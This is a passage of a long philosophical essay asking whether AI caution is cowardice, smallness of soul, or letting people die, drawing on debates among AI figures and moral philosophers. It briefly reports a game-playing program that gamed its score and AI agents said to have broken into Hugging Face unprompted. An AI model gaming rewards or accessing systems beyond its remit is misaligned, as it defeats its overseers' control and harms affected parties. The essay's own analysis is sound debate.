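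Alexander replies that he needs no theory of intelligence. GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense, a later model will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point the models will pass humans. He grants that progress will level off some day, but sees no reason to expect this just below the human level. He also reminds Pinker that in 2022, when language models still failed at sums such as adding one trophy to two, Pinker doubted that larger ones would do much better. GPT-4 had no trouble with such sums, and by October 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. Alexander adds that abilities go together. The models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training.

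Alexander has the stronger argument in this exchange about AI's abilities, and anyone who is still calm because they think AI is weak has misjudged the evidence. But a system can surpass people without harming them. To conclude that superhuman ability would lead to extinction, one also has to believe that the system's aims would conflict with ours and that nobody could stop it.

Pinker's remark about experiments is the stronger half of his argument. However clever a machine is, it can't find out whether a drug is safe without giving it to somebody. This would slow an AI trying to invent a new plague, and also one trying to cure cancer, as Emma Pierson argued. A techno-optimist therefore can't use the point to dismiss the danger and then promise the cures within a few years. The need for experiments may even delay cures more than it protects us, because some harms, such as breaking into computers,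 need no laboratory.

Pinker (2026) returned to the subject in November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, which begins with *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote in 2025. In one of the forecast's endings, a superintelligence cures most diseases, ends poverty and then kills nearly everybody with biological weapons. Pinker observes that Alexander puts the chance of extinction by AI between one in five and one in three, and that the forecasters' most likely year was 2027, then about six weeks away. The jibe is a little unfair, since the passage he quotes puts the killing in mid-2030. Still, published dates can be checked, and if they keep passing without trouble, critics will have better grounds for calling the fear excessive.

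The technology writer Andrew Sharp criticizes AI leaders more for lacking confidence than for being afraid. He says they assume that people will be "completely powerless to intervene", and points out that biological weapons are very hard to make, that launching a nuclear missile takes several people, and that banks keep backups disconnected from any network. If he is right, the cautious are guilty of the despair that Aristotle saw in the coward. Sharp's safeguards are real, but each blocks only one route to disaster. On controlling the AI itself, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the company did not yet have a plan for superintelligence. Having little confidence while there is no plan is not premature despair, though assuming that nobody could ever produce one would be.

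### Danger to oneself and danger to others

Accelerationists often present building AI as the brave course. Courage in the classical sense means facing danger oneself for a worthy end. AI developers do share the danger, since a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill them too. But they also expose about eight billion other people to it, most of whom have no say.

When a choice endangers other people, the question is more about justice than courage. Soldiers may call a general brave for riding at the front of a charge, but whether he was right to order it depends on what there was to win, how many men he expected to lose, and whether he had the authority to risk them. Riding in front would not excuse a reckless order. Likewise, a developer's willingness to die for the future of intelligence reveals something about his character, but it can't justify the risk to his neighbors.

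The same reasoning helps the cautious. Aristotle says in passing that a man is not a coward for fearing an insult to his wife and children. Most people who want AI slowed down fear for their families and strangers as well as themselves. They may exaggerate the danger, but it is odd to call their fear cowardice.

Accelerationists can fairly reply that delay puts other people's lives at risk too. If governments stop AI development for ten years and it would have produced a cure in five, some patients who never agreed to wait will die. They can't opt out of the pause, just as the rest of us can't opt out of superintelligence. So the cautious can't claim that their policy leaves everyone else alone, and they are no braver than the accelerationists when they risk other people's lives.

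Both sides are making decisions for strangers, so neither can win the argument by claiming to be braver. The two risks still differ in other ways. Disease is certain to kill many people every day, whereas an AI catastrophe may never come, which favors the accelerationist. But a catastrophe would kill the patients too, along with everyone who was healthy. And a government that finds its pause was needless can end it and save the patients who are still alive, but nobody could correct the mistake of going ahead if that led to the catastrophe.

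### Clark, Sacks and the question of motive

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay called *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*. He compared people facing AI to a child who is afraid of the shapes in a dark bedroom. When the light goes on, the child's monster is normally a pile of clothes on a chair, but Clark wrote that with AI we find real creatures, which their own makers don't fully understand. His example came from his time at OpenAI, where researchers had trained a program to play a boat-racing game. The program learned to drive in circles hitting targets, even as its boat caught fire, because this scored more points than finishing the race.

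Clark called himself an optimist about the technology and said he was afraid because he expected it to become so powerful. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, answered that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

Sacks attacked Clark's motive, but any danger would exist whether or not Clark profits from warning about it. Sacks could have argued instead that the fear was unwarranted. The boat shows only that a program may pursue its score in a way nobody intended, which is far from showing that a future system will be dangerous. He could also have argued that engineers now catch such faults before they matter. A better test of Clark's fear came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone having asked them to. They showed the same fault as the boat on a much larger scale, although Sharp insists that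 the behavior was not emergent and did very little damage.

Motives do matter when we have to take someone's word. Most people can't assess a frontier model themselves, so they need to know whether the experts who warn them are honest. Alexander discusses the suspicions Burry, Gebru and Sacks voiced in September 2026 that such warnings serve as advertising, distraction or a means of regulatory capture.

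He has good evidence against all of these. Most of Grace's respondents were academics with no company affiliation. Yoshua Bengio, one of the inventors of deep learning, took up the cause without working for a major AI company, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could speak about the danger. Dario Amodei was already debating the destruction of humanity by superintelligence in October 2013, when he had no job in technology and Anthropic didn't exist, so it's unlikely that he invented the fear to help Anthropic's share price. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he told an interviewer that the companies would have to cooperate on safety.

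This refutes the idea that the fear is a pretence, but it doesn't rule out regulatory capture, because a sincere person can still prefer rules that suit his own company. Alexander also raises the question of motive, noting that Yann LeCun, the third of the scientists often called the godfathers of AI, says he isn't worried and runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Neither that figure nor Anthropic's share price proves anything about whether LeCun's or Amodei's arguments are right.

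The other camp has interests too. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Tyler Johnston (2026) used AI tools to collect over 10,000 tweets attacking people who warn about AI, and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult". All nine increased sharply after an Anthropic researcher resigned that September. Johnston traces much of the activity to accounts connected with the White House, the AI industry and its political groups. Andreessen Horowitz, Marc Andreessen's firm, is among them and funds some of the political advocacy.

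Johnston shows that people with money at stake promoted the backlash. His case that they coordinated it is weaker, because a resignation that made news worldwide would have set off many critics at once without any plan. He found some busy accounts with no known ties to the industry, and a few on the left. He also concedes that the groups warning about AI are numerous and well funded. Both camps therefore include people who gain if the public believes them, and a neutral reader should somewhat discount the testimony of both. That leaves the evidence about the machines, which people can judge correctly even if they are frightened or their salary depends on the answer.

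### The charge that the silent are the cowards

Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, thinks that many people who worry about AI are cowardly in what they say about it, not in wanting it slowed down. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, which he wrote in 2025 before the book came out, he complains that many of them are "far too cowardly" with the public and politicians because they believe AI could kill everyone but talk about something milder. He specifies that he is criticizing the content of what they say, not their tone.

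He describes a dinner with an elected official where he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that his own worries were much bigger. He feared superintelligence could wipe out humanity, with the trouble starting in as little as three years.

Soares's main example is SB 1047, a California bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters, some of them his friends, to say openly that AI could cause human extinction and to ask for stronger rules. They didn't, the legislature weakened the bill further, and the governor vetoed it. One drafter concluded that a still milder bill might have become law, but Soares concluded that the bill's mildness had made people suspicious, since anyone who really expected everyone to die would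 be unlikely to ask only for annual reports. Critics such as JD Vance did take it for a plan to protect the big companies.

The charge of cowardice fits well if people keep quiet for fear of looking foolish. But the drafter who softened the bill may simply have thought a softer bill would pass, which is a judgment about tactics. Soares admits that the bill's failure is consistent with both views. His other evidence is that early readers of the book responded well to blunt talk. Of about seven national security professionals he and Yudkowsky approached, five praised it strongly. However, most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment, and Soares was asking his readers to preorder the book. His friend added that courage working in 2025 doesn't show it would have worked in 2023.

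Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, made Soares's complaint from inside the industry. On September 8, 2026, he resigned and wrote on X that the two companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Coxon wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in public "to sound sensible", though he hears the same people express fear.

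Colleagues soon confirmed this, and Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collects their replies. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. Drake Thomas, also of Anthropic, wrote that he would burn his shares for a 1 percent better chance of survival, and that he and his colleagues were scared, not engaged in clever marketing. Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

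Zeteo's writers asked what had taken these people so long. The question is fair to anyone who had hidden their opinion, but more than 1,100 employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier* two months earlier. *Pacing the Frontier* still illustrates Soares's point well, because it discusses losing control but leaves out extinction. Some signatories may have been timid about using the word, while others may have wanted a sentence that a thousand people could sign.

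Coxon gave up money by leaving Anthropic. He told Axios that he left two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested, Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop*. He still holds shares in OpenAI, but accusing OpenAI of gambling with people's lives is unlikely to raise their value. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors, but that he was worried about the corners it would have to cut later. So he was objecting to where the company was heading more than exposing wrongdoing.

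Amodei replied that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and within days he published a plan under which Anthropic would go on building. The blogger paddo (2026) infers in *I Agree With Jacob* that the two men had never disagreed about the facts. If so, whether Amodei can be fairly charged with seeing the danger and lacking the courage to stop depends on why he goes on. He would be a coward in the strict sense if he continued for fear of losing his company or his standing, but at worst rash if he did so because he believed that a careful company at the frontier makes everyone safer. Resigning is not always the braver course either, since it can leave the work to people who worry less.

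Coxon named another fear that keeps the companies going. He told Axios that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" at Anthropic about OpenAI and China, which helped justify pushing ahead. President Trump appeals to the same fear when he warns that a slowdown would only help China. The fear may be justified, since a hostile state with superintelligence would be dangerous. But if a policy is cowardly because frightened people support it, then racing to build AI is cowardly too.

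## Is declining to build superintelligence smallness of soul?

A person can be unafraid and still have a small soul if he is comfortable and sees no reason to attempt anything hard. So a critic can call AI caution small-souled without claiming that anyone is frightened. The critic's complaint is that a civilization able to cure its diseases and settle other planets would rather stay comfortable.

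### Nietzsche's last man

Friedrich Nietzsche gave the most famous description of such people in the prologue to *Thus Spoke Zarathustra* (1883). The prophet Zarathustra tells a crowd to strive towards the superman, a higher kind of human being, and they laugh at him. So he appeals to their pride by describing the most contemptible creature he can think of, the last man. The last men have left the places where life was hard. They work only as a pastime and take care that it doesn't tire them. Nobody wants to be rich or poor, to rule or to obey, because it is too much trouble. They say they have invented happiness, and they blink. Zarathustra expects disgust, but the crowd shouts that he can keep his superman and give them the last man.

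Andreessen ends his manifesto's list of enemies with Nietzsche's last man. He calls technology "the glory of human ambition and achievement", in a line that Jones quotes. Fortune (2023) notes that he offers readers the superman as an alternative to fearing a modern Frankenstein's monster. On this view, people who want to slow AI have stopped wanting anything great, and what they call safety is the comfort that the last man seeks.

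Nietzsche does honor people who take risks. Later in the prologue the tightrope walker falls, and Zarathustra tells the dying man that he made danger his calling and that there is nothing contemptible in that. But the walker risked only his own life, while AI developers also put other people at risk.

### Thiel on stagnation and tyranny

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the surveillance company Palantir, thinks the loss of ambition has already happened. According to The Nation (2025), he told Ross Douthat of the New York Times in June 2025 that the West had entered a long stagnation in the 1970s. Cannon (2025), in *Peter Thiel Recognizes the Antichrist*, summarizes him as arguing that people became anxious about growth, avoided risks and put up regulatory barriers, so only digital technology made much progress. *EA as Antichrist*, a summary of Thiel's views on the Effective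 Altruism Forum, adds that Thiel sees AI as the only promising way out of the stagnation.

Thiel also thinks fear of technology could end in tyranny. In the Hoover Institution's *Apocalypse Now* (2024), he discusses two stories from the early twentieth century, by Vladimir Solovyov and Robert Hugh Benson, in which the Antichrist, the false savior of Christian prophecy, comes to rule the world. Neither writer explains why everyone submits. Thiel's explanation is that since 1945 people have known that weapons could destroy the world, so a ruler who constantly talked about Armageddon could demand almost anything in exchange for "peace and safety". To stop anyone from programming a dangerous AI, Thiel says, a world government would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere". He also thinks that without growth, people would turn nastier as they fought over a fixed amount of wealth. He concedes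 that the new technologies are dangerous but thinks it "even more dangerous not to do them".

He went further in a series of lectures the following year. According to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025), he described this century's Antichrist as "a Luddite who wants to stop all science" and named Eliezer Yudkowsky and Greta Thunberg among the Antichrist's legionnaires.

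The political worry is serious with or without the theology. Inspectors enforcing a worldwide ban would need real power for as long as the danger lasted. Training a frontier model takes large data centers full of specialized chips, which are hard to hide. But if dangerous models came to need much less computing power, inspectors would have to look inside smaller and smaller machines, and a permanent ban would come closer every decade to the keystroke monitoring Thiel fears. A delay of a year or two carries much less of this risk.

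But racing ahead is not a safe way to avoid a world tyranny, because a government that controlled superintelligence could watch everyone far more closely than any government can now. Douthat has suggested to Thiel that the Antichrist might use Palantir's products. Thiel says we should fear the one-world state more than Armageddon because nobody worries about it. That neglect may be a reason to think about the danger more, but it doesn't make the danger larger.

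Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, complains that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel. His better objection is that the theory closes the debate, since nobody can discuss the details of a rule in good faith with an agent of the Antichrist. But he reads a good deal into the essay he is reviewing. In First Things' *The Pope and the Antichrist*, Thiel and his friend Sam Wolfe write mostly about Pope Benedict XVI and say nothing about regulating AI. They do ask how people can "recover faith in the future", a phrase that fairly describes what Thiel thinks the West has lost.

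Many economists explain the stagnation differently. They think progress slowed because researchers had already made the easier discoveries, so each new one takes more people and money. If they are right, fear is less to blame than Thiel believes, but the case for AI is stronger, because AI could do the extra research. Under either explanation, slowing frontier AI doesn't require slowing other technologies. Someone can want a pause in training the largest models and also want more nuclear reactors and faster drug trials.

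### Cowen's plunge

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, appeals directly to self-confidence. Cowen (2023) argues in *There Is No Turning Back on AI* that nearly all living Americans have spent their lives in a bubble "outside of history", with their country dominant and no radical change in technology, and that AI is about to end this. He thinks nobody can foresee the results, just as nobody in Gutenberg's time could foresee the effects of printing. The press helped bring about the scientific revolution and, according to Cowen, the Wars of Religion, but he thinks anyone replaying history would keep it. He therefore recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including extinction, as unlikely.

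He imagines a reader asking whether he would board a plane with no idea whether it could land. He answers that nobody can stay on the ground. He argues that the calm is ending anyway, so we should at least gain something from the disruption. He also asks what kind of civilization lacks the self-confidence to face "a big dose of more intelligence", and wonders whether such a society might perish with or without AI. He concludes that we should "take the plunge", though he supports work on alignment and has funded some.

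Cowen recommends agnosticism, but he expects the good to outweigh the bad considerably, which is also a long-range forecast. People can also judge a technology's near effects even when its distant ones are hard to predict. A commenter under *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential Risk* points out that engineers can predict that a certain design of nuclear plant might melt down. And many unlikely scenarios can add up to a likely outcome. San Francisco's next big earthquake is unlikely to happen on any particular day, but the city is right to prepare for it.

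Cowen's confidence in people is also selective. He trusts civilization to live with superintelligence but rules out international cooperation on AI because governments can't even revive the World Trade Organization. He may be right, since engineers have a better record than diplomats. But if turning away from a great undertaking for lack of self-confidence is small-souled, then refusing to attempt a treaty because treaties are hard is open to the same charge.

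### Does humanity have the power?

Aristotle's great-souled person judges his own worth correctly, while Aquinas's small-souled person refuses to do what he is capable of. Aquinas says this vice can come from ignorance of one's abilities, or from fear of failing at something one wrongly believes is beyond them. A medical student who declines to perform heart surgery is right that it is beyond his abilities, so he isn't small-souled.

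Building superintelligence and controlling it take different abilities. Developers have good reason to be confident that they can build it, now that their models solve major open problems in mathematics. They have much less reason to be confident that they can control it. Evan Hubinger has admitted that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for superintelligence, which suggests that holding back, for now, reflects an accurate view of what people can do. Developers hope to close the gap by having AI systems do much of the safety research. Aquinas wouldn't object in principle, since in his discussion of presumption he quotes Aristotle's remark that what we can do with the help of others we can, in a sense, do ourselves. But this is only true if the helpers are reliable, and researchers are still trying to find out whether AI systems are.

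Accelerationists can reply that nobody discovers his powers without trying anything. They are right, and a rule that stopped safety research along with everything else would deserve the criticism. But people usually test their powers in attempts they can survive and repeat. After a fire during a ground test killed three Apollo astronauts in January 1967, NASA flew no crew for 21 months while engineers redesigned the capsule. It still landed men on the Moon in July 1969, and nobody calls the delay small-souled. The accusers have a better example in what came afterwards. Astronauts left the Moon in December 1972, and for more than fifty years nobody went back to its surface. Governments had other uses for the money, but if a civilization can be small-souled, giving up something it has already shown it can do is a plausible instance.

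It is also unclear whose soul would be small. Aristotle's small-souled man underrates himself and holds back from deeds he could do. Only a few thousand people have any part in building frontier AI, so a retired bus driver who votes to stop them isn't holding back from a great work he could do himself. The charge makes more sense against researchers who could solve the safety problem and don't try, or against a government that could pay for the attempt and prefers not to think about it.

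### Letting machines do the thinking

Critics of the techno-optimists can also use Nietzsche's last man against them. City Journal's *Was Nietzsche a Techno-Optimist?* argues that the last man is a product of technological abundance, and that Nietzsche would probably have dismissed Andreessen's optimism as another secular version of Christianity. A society in which machines did the research, the governing and most of the work would suit the last man very well.

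The clearest example so far of what such a society might lose comes from mathematics. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration signed by him and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the subject's best-known prize. It appeared a week after AI had solved one of the biggest open problems in the field, as Howlett (2026) notes in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*. The medallists accept that AI can now solve such problems and could speed up genuine study, but they object to companies treating famous problems as a benchmark. Until recently, a solution was a sure sign that somebody had understood something new, and other mathematicians then spent years simplifying the argument until a student could learn it from a textbook. The medallists write that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and that mass-producing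 answers could "destroy fertile ground".

They don't ask for a pause in AI development, and several of them don't oppose the technology. In April, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) described Tao as excited by what AI would let mathematicians do. Akshay Venkatesh, another Fields medallist, was more cautious in the same article and feared that mathematicians would lose the direct experience of understanding.

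In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, gave the answer that accelerationists would give. He argues that new tools, from symbolic calculation to computer-assisted proof, have changed what counts as understanding before. Even the human proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Scientists once put enormous effort into finding a ship's longitude. Satellites do it now, and nobody misses the difficulty. Nguyen wants mathematicians to be curious about what lies beyond the old problems and to pursue "new horizons". In the same post, M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding is the goal but finds it strange that institutions should reward output for decades and then blame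 machines for producing it.

Longitude is a weak comparison because sailors only wanted to know where they were, while many mathematicians also care about working out the answer. Chess would have been a better example for Nguyen, because people have kept playing as enthusiastically as ever since a computer beat the world champion in 1997. But Nietzsche's last men also keep busy, with work that has become a pastime, so even the chess example doesn't settle whether people would still attempt anything that mattered.

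Nguyen is most persuasive about tools that people direct, which include most of today's AI. Few supporters of caution want to take these away. Superintelligence would by definition be better than people at nearly everything, including deciding what is worth exploring, so the history of tools is a poor guide to how it would affect human ambition. But refusing to build it wouldn't guarantee that people stay ambitious, since they could become complacent with the AI they already have.

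### Nielsen's wise optimism

The physicist Michael Nielsen, who wrote an online book about neural networks, came to doubt in the late 2010s whether he should work on AI. He considered taking the book down and becoming an anti-AI activist. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) explains that he feared a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple way for a small group to do catastrophic damage. Somebody may discover one as people understand the world better, and superintelligence would probably make that happen sooner. He argues that even an obedient superintelligence would be dangerous, because somebody like the Aum Shinrikyo cult, which wanted to kill nearly everyone, might give it orders.

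Nielsen has large ambitions for the future. He imagines an end to hunger and aging, minds that surpass ours in richness as much as ours surpass a rock, and many new kinds of being living alongside humans in "a loving plurality of posthumanities". He thinks optimists make the future, and that whether it is good or bad depends on whether they are wise or foolish. He compares accelerationists who deny the danger to a cancer patient who decides to "choose optimism" and carries on as though nothing were wrong. Gary Marcus, who has founded two AI companies, made a similar reply to Andreessen in *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?*, where he calls himself a techno-optimist and says this means working on the risks.

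Nielsen calls his own position "coceleration", the acceleration of safety and capabilities together. His idea of safety extends well beyond well-behaved AI to protections spread throughout society, some of which no company would find it profitable to supply. If safety can't keep up, somebody has to slow capabilities down, and a cocelerationist starts to look like a supporter of pacing. Nielsen also allows that some recipes for ruin may have no defense. His extreme example is a cheap way to make a large black hole on Earth, where the only protection would probably be to suppress the science that leads to it. So even a very ambitious person can favor renouncing something permanently if the danger it poses is permanent.

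The charge is strongest against people who would refuse superintelligence forever, even after researchers had learned to control it, because they like things as they are. It also has force against a pause that could end only with proof that nothing could go wrong, which nobody will ever have, and against a pause in which nobody did any safety work. Both pauses resemble burying the money in the parable. The charge is weaker against a delay used to prepare. Yudkowsky, who wants a worldwide ban, has suggested using the time to make people more intelligent, so that they can solve problems that defeat today's researchers. A last man would hardly take on such a project. Some people may even reject superintelligence permanently because they want humans to govern themselves and do their own mathematics, no matter how much wealth and how many cures they give up. Accusers can call this a terrible choice,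 but they can hardly call it love of comfort, since these people are turning down the most comfortable future anyone has offered them.

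## Is delaying AI a way of killing people who could have been saved?

Anyone who stops superintelligence stops it for everybody, including patients who are waiting for a cure and would gladly take the risk. When Andreessen calls the resulting deaths a form of murder, he assumes that AI would have prevented them, that slowing AI keeps it from arriving in time, and that stopping a rescue is morally like killing. How soon AI could cure anyone is very uncertain. But even if AI would save these patients and a slowdown would delay it until after they died, Andreessen would still have to show that stopping a rescue is morally like killing, which philosophers have debated for more than fifty years.

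### Killing and letting die

Most people think it is worse to kill someone than to let someone die. Philippa Foot, the British philosopher who began the modern debate in 1967, pointed out that we think it much worse to murder someone for the price of a winter coat than to withhold the same money from Oxfam. As Fiona Woollard explains in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, Foot held that someone does harm by starting a fatal sequence of events, or by keeping one going when it would have stopped. Someone who fails to stop the sequence, or who removes an obstacle in its way, only allows harm. Foot also thought that our right not to suffer interference is stronger than our right to be helped, so killing needs more justification than failing to save. The people who want AI slowed down did not cause the patients' cancer, so on Foot's account they would at most be letting the patients die.

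James Rachels, an American philosopher, replied in 1975 with two cases. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bathtub. Jones goes to the bathroom to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him to drown. Rachels thought Smith was no worse than Jones, and concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. If most killings are worse, that is because of something else, such as the motive.

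The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* collects the replies. Frances Kamm imagines that the drowned boy could come back to life if somebody else died for him. She thinks we could rightly kill Smith, who drowned him, but not Jones, who let him drown, which suggests that the two men are not morally equivalent. Warren Quinn separates how hard an act is to justify from how bad it is when nothing justifies it. The police need less reason to enter your home than other citizens do, but an unjustified break-in by the police is at least as bad as one by a burglar. Likewise, letting someone die may be easier to justify than killing, but a man who does it for no good reason is as wicked as a killer.

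Quinn's point partly supports Andreessen. If a minister slowed AI on a whim, knowing that patients would die, it would be fair to call him no better than a killer. But Rachels designed his bathtub case so that neither Smith nor Jones had an excuse. Advocates of AI caution do have a reason, and we can't use the case to judge whether it is good enough.

### Taking away the net

Unlike Jones, who did nothing, a government that bans an AI model acts. Jeff McMahan's *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid* (1993) describes a man who jumps from a burning building when a firefighter has put a net where he will land. In one version, the man's enemy takes the net away. In another, the firefighter moves it to catch two people jumping from a different building. The man dies either way, but McMahan thinks that the enemy kills him and the firefighter lets him die. On his account, withdrawing help counts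 as letting someone die, rather than killing them, when the person withdrawing the help also provided it, and it either needed more from them or had not yet begun to work.

It therefore matters who slows AI down. When Anthropic delays training its own next model, it withholds its own help, which has not yet reached anyone, so at worst it lets people die. A government that forbids a company to build a model is more like the enemy in McMahan's example, because it interferes with help that somebody else would provide, as the enemy interferes with somebody else's net. David Sacks told the companies to slow down by themselves and leave the law alone. McMahan's account offers an unexpected argument for that position, because it makes voluntary delay easier to defend than compulsory delay.

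Even a ban only stops the firefighter from fetching a net. It doesn't remove one that is already in place. Several philosophers discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treat obstructing a rescue as a separate category. Matthew Hanser calls it preventing people from being saved, and thinks it is normally no worse than letting them die, but worse if the means of rescue don't belong to the person who interferes. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland think we should sacrifice more to avoid removing a barrier to harm than to avoid merely allowing harm, but less than to avoid doing harm.

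Persson and Savulescu (2005), in *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid*, suspect that McMahan classifies some withdrawals of aid as letting die because he already thinks them permissible. On their analysis, a doctor who switches off a respirator causes the patient's death, whoever owns the machine. But they think it absurd to forbid a doctor to withdraw treatment he was free never to start, so they conclude that causing a death isn't always harder to justify than letting one happen. If they are right, Andreessen can't show that delaying AI is wrong just by showing that it kills people.

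In a passage Stafforini reproduces in *doing and allowing*, McMahan himself finds it hard to believe that the way someone brings about an outcome "could be more important than the nature of the outcome itself". Anyone who shares this doubt will want to know how many people live and die under each policy.

### A truckload of medicine

Suppose a truck is carrying a drug to a hospital where 100 patients will die within days without it. A checkpoint official has a report that the drug may be contaminated, and she can turn the truck back.

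If the contamination could harm only the patients who take the drug, she should almost certainly let it through. They will die without it, so turning the truck back saves none of them. Even if the report is 90 percent likely to be true, she would be taking away their only chance, provided that they know about the danger and want the drug anyway. (How much risk dying people should accept for their own sake is a separate question.)

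Now suppose the contamination is an infection that would spread from the hospital and kill all 10,000 people in the town, including the patients. If the chance of contamination is *p*, an average of 10,000 × *p* people die if she lets the truck through, and 100 die if she turns it back. Turning it back therefore leads to fewer expected deaths when *p* is above 1 percent, and more when *p* is below 1 percent.

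Calling her a killer doesn't change this calculation. If stopping a rescue is as bad as killing, the deaths on both sides count equally and the threshold stays at 1 percent. It changes only for people who think killing is worse than preventing a rescue. They will say that whoever delivers the infection kills the townspeople, while the official only keeps the patients from being saved. If a killing counts double, she may turn the truck back once the chance of contamination passes half a percent. The ordinary distinction between killing and letting die therefore favors caution. Andreessen has good reason to deny this distinction, but he then has to argue about the numbers.

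The official could also hold the truck for a day and test the cargo. If five patients die during the wait and the test is reliable, holding the truck is worth it when the chance of contamination is above about one in 2,000, because most patients still get the drug if it is clean. But if nobody runs the test, or the test can't detect the infection, five people die for nothing. This is roughly why Amodei rejected a pause in 2023, when he thought there was nothing worth testing, but asked for pacing in 2026.

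Her motives matter too. If her brother sells a rival drug and the report is only a pretext, she is close to being a murderer, and so is an executive who backs a pause to keep a competitor's cure off the market. An honest official foresees the patients' deaths but doesn't want them. She would be delighted if they recovered some other way, and she would still have protected the town. Many philosophers think that foreseen but unintended harm is easier to justify than intended harm. She may still have killed the patients, just as a driver who swerves into one pedestrian to avoid hitting several has killed without meaning to. But murder usually means killing with intent or with extreme indifference to life. By using the word, Andreessen makes an accusation about people's state of mind, which he would have to support separately.

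Accelerationists may object that if harm we do counts for more than harm we allow, the safest course will always be to do nothing. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill have similarly argued that almost anything we do in daily life may lead to unforeseeable harm in the distant future, so a rule against doing harm seems to require us to do as little as possible. Charlotte Unruh answers that doing harm needs special justification only when the act, judged beforehand, raises somebody's risk. The truck lowers the patients' risk of dying but raises that of a healthy baker down the street, so the baker has the stronger complaint. Fast AI development might likewise make a patient with advanced cancer safer but not her healthy granddaughter.

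### The invisible graveyard

Economists who criticize drug regulation argued that delay causes preventable deaths long before anyone applied the argument to AI. According to Henninger's *Drug Lag*, until 1962 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) checked only whether new drugs were safe, and it had sixty days to object. After thalidomide, a sedative, caused birth defects in several thousand babies in Europe, Congress gave the agency power to judge whether drugs worked as well, and companies had to run more trials. *Deadly Overcaution*, published by the free-market advocacy group CEI, cites studies finding that the FDA's requirements had more than doubled the cost of developing an approved drug, though it admits that the agency's defenders dispute the size of the effect. The economist Sam Peltzman argued that the new rules reduced the flow of new drugs. Truth on the Market's *A Brief History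 of the US Drug Approval Process* (2023) considers it possible, "perhaps even probable", that the delays have killed more people than the extra caution saved.

The economist Alex Tabarrok described these victims in FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015). He wrote that newspapers can find some of the people killed by a bad drug the FDA approved, but those who die because it failed to approve a good one are in an "invisible graveyard". The Daily Signal gives the example of beta blockers, heart drugs that the FDA stopped approving for a time because they caused cancer in animals. When the agency approved the first one for heart attack survivors in 1981, it said the drug might save up to 17,000 lives a year. The Daily Signal concludes that as many as 100,000 people had died waiting, which is an upper limit because it multiplies the agency's highest estimate by about six years.

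Critics of the FDA have a good explanation for why regulators err on the side of delay. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* gives the example of a hypothetical boy called Tommy. If a new drug kills him, reporters interview his parents and Congress questions the officials, but if he dies because a drug is still awaiting approval, even his parents may never know it existed. Henry Miller led the FDA team that reviewed genetically engineered insulin in the early 1980s. He was ready to recommend approval after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor's refusal to sign was cowardice in the strict sense, because the supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but feared how bad a quick approval would look if anything went wrong.

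Critics are right that a death is just as bad when nobody can name the victim. The victims of a slowdown in AI would be even harder to identify than Tommy, because nobody would know which cure had failed to arrive. But the people whom caution saves are invisible too. American regulators delayed approving thalidomide, and many Americans now in their sixties don't know that the delay spared them from being born with missing or malformed limbs.

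Anyone who counts deaths from delay must also count deaths from haste. The FDA's critics usually count both, admitting that faster approvals might kill hundreds of people but thinking the change worthwhile if it saves thousands. Scott Alexander, quoted in Cochrane (2021), reads a study by Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat as finding the agency slightly too aggressive for a few diseases but much too conservative overall. That study could draw on evidence about real drugs, and nobody has comparable evidence about superintelligence. Andreessen counts only deaths from delay. Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, asked him about the lives that AI could end. If preventable deaths are a form of murder, that includes deaths that another month of testing would have prevented.

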